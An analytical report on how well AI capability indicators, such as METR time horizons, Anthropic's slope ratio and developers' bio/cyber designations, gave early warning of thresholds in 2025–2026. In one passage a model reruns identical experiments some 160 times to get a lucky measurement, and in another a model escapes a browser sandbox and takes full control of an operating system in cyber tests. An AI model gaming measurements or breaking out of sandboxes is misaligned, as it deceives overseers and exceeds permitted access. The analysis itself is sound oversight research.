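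In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a government had set a trigger level of 24 hours, it could not have told whether Mythos had reached it.

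The logistic curve shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the test includes nothing longer. With the earlier β of 0.6, its 50% horizon would be 40 hours, but it would be 23 hours if β were 0.9 and 88 hours if β were 0.4. Without longer tasks, the data provide little evidence about which of these slopes is right.

A test's ceiling can also hide an acceleration. If the true horizon grew from 16 to 64 hours while the test could show only "at least 16", measured growth would be zero, and an indicator based on growth would fail just as models became more capable.

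In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that Mythos exceeded the range METR's tasks can measure only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where METR estimated Mythos's horizon at about four hours, well within that range. But the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings behind, so at four months per doubling it would reach the same limit only about nine months later. METR says that measuring horizons at much higher success rates, such as 99%, would require many more tasks and be more sensitive to broken ones.

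### Other forecasts with a date

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate because recent growth might be faster. In March she decided this was far too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66, and which had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now expected more than 100 hours by December, if horizons that long could still be measured.

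Given the November figure of 27 hours, her first forecast looks much better than her revision. Another six weeks at METR's latest growth rate would bring the horizon to about 35 hours, still inside her original range. This comparison is uncertain because the tasks have changed and both forecasts referred to the old kind of task. Still, the revision relied heavily on one new model's estimate, which had a very wide interval, and single raw counts were poor indicators for salmon for the same reason.

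Before METR published its result for Mythos, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about six hours. The 50% prediction fell inside METR's interval, but the interval was wide enough to include almost any plausible number. The 80% prediction was a better test, and the measured value was about four hours, a third lower than predicted. Todd had described six hours as six months of progress in two months, so the lower result weakens the case that Mythos marked a sudden acceleration. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* also forecast 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, but METR's list of results, whose latest entry dates from May 2026, has no measurement for that model.

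Faster-than-exponential forecasts have done worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario in which AI systems soon automate AI research. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, read its curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and doubted it because GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about one hour in February 2026, so the curve was at least four times too high. But growth was so fast that Mythos reached about four hours when METR tested it in March, only three months late.

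The gap then widened. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the original scenario predicted models would by now complete tasks that take people months. A working month is about 167 hours, more than six times the 27 hours METR found, and METR's figure requires success only half the time.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their long-run trend to forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. That period has not yet begun. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, even a horizon that doubled every seven months would reach 167 hours by June 2028, before the forecast range. With a doubling every four months, it would reach 167 hours in autumn 2027.

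### Benchmark tasks and real research

All these forecasts take a benchmark score as the outcome. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a different one, the estimated share of the company's own research tasks that its agents completed without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Progress was fast here too. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Fitting a logistic curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or a doubling about every five months. That rate lies between the two forecasts from March 2025, but the October horizon is only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

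Part of the gap arises because the testers who set METR's task times are skilled but new to each project. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. Real research is also messier than tasks a computer can score. At 80% success, Naam estimates horizons of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

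A warning set to trigger at an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tasks would have been issued in February 2026, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of the company's own four-to-eight-hour tasks.

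## Anthropic's slope ratio and the acceleration of AI research

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns how fast its models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, introduced an indicator for this threshold called the slope ratio, which divides the recent slope of a capability trend by its earlier slope. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has accelerated. The ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the method, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Evidence from the next seven months can be used to check both the apparent acceleration and Anthropic's reasons for discounting it.

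### Two years of progress in one

The threshold is roughly the point at which AI speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic fears a feedback loop in which each model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and it wants to detect it early. A company can also speed up because it hires more people, buys more chips or has a good idea, so in April Anthropic counted only the acceleration that came from AI.

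The slope ratio can't separate these causes, so Anthropic used it as a first screen. The company reasoned that if overall progress has not sped up, AI can't have sped it up. If progress has sped up, people have to find out why. In ROC terms, such a screen should have a very high true positive rate, and a high false positive rate is acceptable because an investigation follows.

The screen can still miss a real speedup from AI. Suppose research problems became hard enough to halve the speed of progress, while help from AI doubled it. The trend would stay straight and the ratio would be 1.

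### Breakpoints and record-setting models

The trend uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few tests link the internal results to the public ones, which is another reason not to compare AECI scores with public ECI scores.

Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models and drops every model that did not beat the previous best. For the period up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, this leaves eight models. The rule keeps small, cheap models from pulling the trend down, but it also means that only a new record can change the ratio. If a company released five disappointing models in a row, its ratio would not change. Record scores are also the most likely to include some luck.

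Next, Anthropic chooses a breakpoint, fits one line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview. These are the two extreme results:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
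| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The card doesn't specify a trigger level for the ratio. The obvious choice is 2, since the threshold is a doubling, and at that level whether there is a warning depends only on the breakpoint.

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, so the ratios differ because of the recent window. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, that window is two months long and contains one new model. An error of 2 points in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by about 12 points a year and the ratio by about 0.8. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the window is about four and a half months long, and the same error would change the ratio by about 0.3.

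Errors of that size are plausible. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them helped to measure its score precisely. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large.

The choice of date can also distort a slope measured over such a short window. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the steeper of the two later slopes would have been about 45 points a year instead of 67.4. Employees had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

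### The walk-forward check

An analyst who looks for a bend at the end of a short, noisy record will often find one. Anthropic therefore repeated the calculation at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

This is the right check, and it could have supplied something close to a false positive rate. If none of the earlier models had crossed the threshold, the share of their release dates with a ratio above 2 would show how often the indicator gives a false warning. However, the card gives no ratios from the check and reports only that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend.

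Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how the ratio changed. The trend still bent upwards, but the size of the bend varied significantly. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

### Why Anthropic discounted the signal

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the identifiable gains, who had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because the advances are secret. Anthropic did give external reviewers some more detail.

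Anthropic also argued that the slope measures past progress rather than the future progress that the threshold concerns. Earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, and its own contribution would appear only in its successors. Even if AI had caused the bend, an earlier model would have been responsible.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. He is right that the argument offers little reassurance, but it does point to a weakness of the slope ratio as an early warning. The ratio gives no lead time, because the company has been using a model for months by the time that model's successors have raised the slope.

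Another reason came from Anthropic's follow-up on claims from the first few weeks of internal use, when several employees credited Mythos Preview with a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it investigated only claims of success and would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

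The remaining reason was that faster employees do not produce equally faster progress, which depends on a calculation discussed below.

Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's extensive use of Mythos Preview, which was separate from all four. The model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one case it ran about 160 further experiments on a program it was speeding up, most of them with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

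But AI can speed up research a great deal without replacing anyone. METR (2026) made this criticism in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It also found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. Anthropic had considered the possibility in April and thought it unlikely. By October, AI was speeding up the company's research mainly by assisting people, so METR's criticism was justified.

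### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, since ideas also have to be tested on scarce computers. It estimated that a doubling would require an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40x.

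Greenblatt reached a very different figure. He starts from a formula for the speed of research:

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is how many times faster the staff work, and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If C stays at 1 and L is 4, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Overall progress would be twice as fast if staff worked about 5.3 times as fast.

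The exponent on L matters a great deal. Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give these results:

| Exponent on staff speed | Overall progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

This formula gives Anthropic's figure of about 40 only if the exponent is about 0.25, which is outside Greenblatt's range. He also cites an AI Futures Project model that would require a staff speed of about 8.

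Greenblatt doubted the figure of 4, so he did not conclude that Anthropic was close to the threshold. In his formula, L is how many times faster employees would have to work without AI to be as useful to the company as they are with it, counting meetings and thinking as well as coding. He guessed that L was about 1.55, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. An employee might truthfully report finishing a task four times as fast even if nobody would have bothered with that task before. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses.

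Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who also worked on METR's time-horizon study, calculated that this implied researchers' effective output had more than doubled under every economic model he tried. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling staff speed would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

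### Releases after Mythos Preview

Nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 1.0 point above a line fitted to the earlier record-setting models, which is within the normal error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. At the earlier rate of progress, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

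The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as evidence that Mythos Preview had beaten the trend because it was a larger model. If AI had been speeding up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too. But Opus 4.7 came too soon after Mythos Preview to benefit much from it, so this was a weak test of what Mythos Preview itself could do for research. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, since it did not beat the record.

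The new line had a slope of 13.6 points a year, compared with 15.7 in the earlier card, although both lines end at Opus 4.6. This change in the baseline is enough to reverse the result. Dividing the later slope of 28.8 by 13.6 gives 2.1, just above a trigger level of 2, whereas the original calculation gave 1.86. A full recalculation might have changed the later slope as well.

The next releases added little to the record. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic then released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners and did not have those safeguards. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.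 Of these releases, only the Fable and Mythos pair could have changed the slope ratio.

Anthropic's own estimates were rising, however. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

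METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. True values of 1.97 and 2.03 would mean almost the same thing for safety, and no available measurement could distinguish them.

In September, Anthropic published estimates that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The February figure supports the company's claim that people were responsible for the advances in Mythos Preview, although a model can contribute to work it doesn't lead. The August figure doesn't measure speed. As Greenblatt points out, AI could do 90% of the work and still be far less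 useful than staff who worked ten times as fast.

### METR's October assessment

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

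Much of the public evidence comes from a new slope ratio, which compares how fast AECI scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before. METR added three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, and found a ratio of 1.9. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's card for a recent Haiku model had given a ratio of about 1.7 without the latest internal models. An outsider who saw only public releases would therefore have measured a smaller acceleration and detected it later.

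The slope ratio of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR varied the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The slope ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would raise its ratio.

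A single jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. If the old trend of 13.6 points a year continued and Mythos Preview added a permanent 5.8 points, growth over a year containing the jump would be 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. Over two years it would be only 1.2 times the old rate, so each later model helps distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. METR found a lasting change more likely given the newest unreleased models.

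dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination also fitted quite well, with a jump at Mythos Preview and then a line 1.63 times as steep as before. The acceleration would then be real but further from a doubling.

| Version of the slope ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| With the three unreleased models | 1.9 |
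| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other developers | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line | 1.63 |

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess was that AI now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

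This is a judgement, not a measurement, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

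The October figures are a rough test of Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would require a staff uplift of about 40. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported half that for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

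If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. A 12-fold uplift would then have brought Anthropic most of the way to a doubling. Greenblatt's formula doesn't fit the poll either, because it implies that staff who really worked 12 times as fast would make overall progress almost three times as fast. He had warned that such polls don't measure the quantity in his formula, and METR considered these polls very loose evidence. Anthropic's April calculation now looks too reassuring, but the correct figure can't be worked out from the polls.

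Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the narrower conclusion that if extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace, a shortage of computers for experiments can't be as severe a limit as some economists had supposed. The shortage could still become that severe later.

### Scoring the April signal

The definition of the threshold also changed between the signal and the outcome. In April, Anthropic asked whether AI alone had doubled the pace, whereas the July policy required only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. If the overall pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have crossed the July threshold but fallen slightly short of the April one, because AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its original level.

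In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the July threshold. She did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

Whether the April signal was correct therefore depends on the later status used to score it:

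| Later status | Score for the April signal |
|---|---|
| Progress stayed faster than the old trend | True warning |
| AI had already doubled the pace by April 2026 | Probably a false warning |
| Anthropic crosses the July threshold within twelve months | Probably a true warning |
| AI alone doubles the pace within twelve months | Undecided |

The third row is the fairest test of an early warning because it uses the company's current threshold and allows time for the danger to develop. By that test, the April signal now looks like a true warning, but this is unproven because the evidence for a doubling is still compatible with a ratio well below 2. If the models of 15 July crossed the threshold, the warning came about 14 weeks earlier.

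Such a warning would be partly right by accident. Human research and a larger model probably caused much of the bend that Anthropic measured in April, while AI became the main cause of the acceleration later. ROC analysis would still count the case as a true positive, because it considers only whether there was a warning and whether the outcome occurred. Anthropic's reasons for discounting the signal may have been mostly correct about Mythos Preview but a poor guide to the months that followed.

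The breakpoint at Opus 4.6 gave the clearest warning but the worst forecast. On METR's graph, scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025. Anthropic calculated 28.8 points a year with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and 67.4 with a breakpoint at Opus 4.6. The close match makes the lower figure look like a better forecast than it was, because about half of METR's period had already passed by April. Still, the Opus 4.5 breakpoint was the more accurate one, and a company that used it with a trigger level of 2 would have received no warning, because its ratio was 1.86.

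## Warnings and compute limits checked against developers' safety designations

Anthropic's slope ratio covers one threshold at one company. Biological and cyber thresholds offer more cases, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide whether each major model has reached them and publish the decision, usually in a report called a system card. Researchers can check three indicators against these decisions, or designations: a developer's explicit warning that a threshold is near, a test score that triggers closer review, and the amount of computation used to train the model.

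### The record of designations

The companies name their levels differently. OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines High in cybersecurity as removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Until April 2025, OpenAI also rated models Low or Medium.

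Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. In 2025 it instead assessed whether a model needed a package of safeguards called ASL-3. Google has critical capability levels, each with an alert level below it.

| Date | Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o3-mini (OpenAI) | Medium | Low |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Below ASL-3 | No threshold set |
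| 25 February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI) | Medium | Medium |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Below critical level | Alert level reached, below critical level |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Below High | Below High |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 as a precaution | No threshold set |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High as a precaution | Below High |
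| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | High as a precaution | Below High |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Below critical level | Alert level reached, below critical level |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Treated as High | Below High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | Treated as High | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Treated as High | High as a precaution |
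| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | CB-1 safeguards, judged below CB-2 | No threshold set |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Treated as CB-1, judged below CB-2 | No threshold set |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Treated as High | Treated as High, judged below Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Treated as High | Critical |

The ratings moved quickly. OpenAI rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity, and about 19 months later it rated Astra Critical.

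The table contains far fewer independent cases than rows. An early version of o3 powered deep research, and ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family. After OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology, it did the same for the major models that followed, so those later rows are weak evidence of whether anyone saw the change coming. OpenAI also designated updated August versions of two GPT-5.6 models separately. The four useful events are the first time each company applied each level: Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in biology, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra in cybersecurity.

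A test that counted only formal designations would also miss dangerous models that had none, such as Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave that model only to selected partners, largely because it could on its own find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company's scaling policy did not require this restriction.

### Explicit warnings

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it Medium in biology, but several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold soon and began putting more money into safeguards. In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted the company's head of safety systems, who expected some of o3's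 successors to reach that level. In July, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user.

Anthropic gave a similar warning when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying there was a substantial chance that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Three months later, it activated those safeguards for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. BGR reported that the safeguards strengthened protections against help with bioweapons.

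OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) predicted in November that the company's models would soon cross the High threshold for cybersecurity. In April, when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert level for cyberattacks, Google had warned more tentatively that a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months.

| Warning | Level | First designation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
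| Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | ASL-3, biology | Claude Opus 4 | 87 days |
| OpenAI, 25 February 2025 | High, biology | ChatGPT agent | 142 days |
| OpenAI, 18 June 2025 | High, biology | ChatGPT agent | 29 days |
| Google, April 2025 | Critical level, cyber | None by Gemini 3 Pro, seven months later | None |
| OpenAI, 18 November 2025 | High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex | 79 days |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Critical, cyber | GPT-6 Astra | 25 days |

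All four first designations followed a warning. Three of the warnings came at least 79 days ahead, but only one came more than 90 days ahead and none came as much as six months ahead, whereas bank regulators ask for two to three years' notice.

The shortest notice came before the most serious designation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on tests from the previous few days. This was an early assessment of a model OpenAI already had, not a forecast of a future one. Less than a month earlier, the company had ruled out Critical capability for GPT-5.6, and its summary of that model's main risks did not predict that the next model would reach that level. The August warning was still useful, as OpenAI isolated its test environments and strengthened the protection of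 the model's weights.

The score depends heavily on the forecast window. There are four forecasts to check, excluding the August warning, which concerned a model already under test, and OpenAI's repeated warning in June. If the company's next model in the table must reach the level for a warning to count as correct, only Anthropic's was correct. OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini below High after its February biology warning, and GPT-5.2-Codex below High after its November cyber warning. In both cases, OpenAI designated the following model High. With a six-month window, three of the four warnings were correct.

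Calculating a false positive rate also requires cases in which a level was not reached. OpenAI's cards supply some, including for a third threshold, AI self-improvement. This table uses a six-month window and counts a warning only if the company predicted a crossing, or in Google's case raised an alert:

| | Level reached within six months | Level not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (biology), deep research (biology), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (cyber) | 1: Gemini 2.5 Pro (cyber) |
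| No warning | 1: GPT-5.6 (Critical cyber) | 3: deep research (cyber and self-improvement), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (self-improvement) |

The true positive rate is 3/4 and the false positive rate is 1/4, which suggests the warnings are informative. But the false positive rate depends heavily on which cards with no warning and no crossing go into the table. Including all of them would push the rate towards zero without any improvement in the warnings. A fair test would fix the list of developers, thresholds and dates before looking at the outcomes.

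Another problem is that the company that gives the warning later chooses the designation, often using the same tests and the same advisory group. A correct warning may therefore show only that the company did what it planned to do. OpenAI had promised, in a passage that BGR quotes, not to release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Such a rule gives a company a reason to delay the designation until its safeguards are ready, so the timing may partly reflect the state of the safeguards instead of the model's abilities.

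### Designation under doubt

Three of the four first designations were precautions. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the level, so it applied the safeguards.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and that it scored below the median expert on correcting laboratory protocols. Outside biologists at SecureBio, a nonprofit, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who used a version without the usual refusals found it close to a specialist on knowledge questions but less reliable at carrying out tasks. It also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

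OpenAI argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together move a model across the threshold. An indicator based only on the gain since o3 would probably have missed this combined effect.

OpenAI's precautionary designation of GPT-5.3-Codex can easily be mistaken for a finding. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing it as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is more careful about ChatGPT agent and interprets its designation as OpenAI's belief that there is a risk.

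A company can be right to take a precaution even when the model is probably safe. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards and *M* the net harm that safeguards would prevent if the model is dangerous. Safeguards are worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means:

p > C / (C + M)

If *M* is 20 times *C*, the company should act at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%. Most models designated near that probability would turn out to be below the threshold, but the decisions to designate them would still be sensible.

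Developers' safety designations are a poor substitute in an ROC test for knowing which models are actually dangerous. Suppose a company designates ten models, some only as a precaution, and just four are dangerous. An indicator that flagged only those four would have a true positive rate of 40%, because the test would count the other six as misses, while an indicator that flagged all ten would have a rate of 100%.

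The choice of later status also changes the results for explicit warnings. Four events count if the company only has to have treated the model as having reached the level, and three of them had at least 79 days' notice. Only Astra, with 25 days' notice, counts if the company has to have concluded that the model had reached the level. OpenAI supported that conclusion with direct evidence, reporting that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

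The doubt about the other designations may never be resolved. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still called the High rating in biology precautionary and said that laboratory studies with human participants might change it. Anthropic explains that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may spend less effort deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. That is a reasonable use of staff time, but without that answer researchers can't tell whether past warnings were correct.

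The wording of a threshold can also leave doubt about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading of its CB-2 definition, Mythos Preview and many other models already give significant help to the relevant groups, simply by making them more productive. It judged Mythos Preview to be below CB-2 because it reads the threshold as requiring a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert. In trials where biology PhD graduates planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, nobody produced a plan without critical flaws. Two months later, Anthropic judged its new model, Mythos 5, to be below CB-2 as well, but called this judgement much less clear than the earlier one. It thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That assessment is also a warning that an analyst could score against Anthropic's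 rulings on later models.

### Tests that always or never trigger

Developers also set trigger levels on individual tests. OpenAI says that when a score reaches or approaches the level, its internal Safety Advisory Group analyses the data further and then decides whether to change the model's designation.

In one of Anthropic's AI-research tests, a model tries to speed up a small language-model training program, and the trigger level is a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview achieved speedups of 16.5, 34 and 51.9 times, respectively. Anthropic nevertheless judged that none of them had crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research.

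If those judgements are right, the false positive rate is 3/3, or 100%. The true positive rate can't be calculated, because none of the three models crossed the threshold. Once a model does cross it, that model will almost certainly trigger the warning too, and both rates will be 100%. An indicator that always gives a warning catches every dangerous model but can't distinguish them from safe ones. If four of 20 models are dangerous, all 20 get a warning and 20% of the warnings are correct, which is the base rate the company would have known without the test.

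A higher trigger level might make the indicator more useful, since the three speedups differ. If the next model achieved a speedup of 60 and crossed the threshold, a trigger level of 55 would separate the four models perfectly. But an analyst would have chosen that level after seeing the result, and, as with time horizons, the release date would separate the models equally well.

Such tests can still be useful before models pass them. Until its 2026 policy, Anthropic described some of its tests as "rule-outs", meaning that a low score was evidence that a model was below a threshold. A low score is reassuring only if the test has a very high true positive rate. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule models out. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of many of its most objective tests. The company then had to rely more on performance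 trends, which are noisy and backward-looking, and on its staff's subjective impressions.

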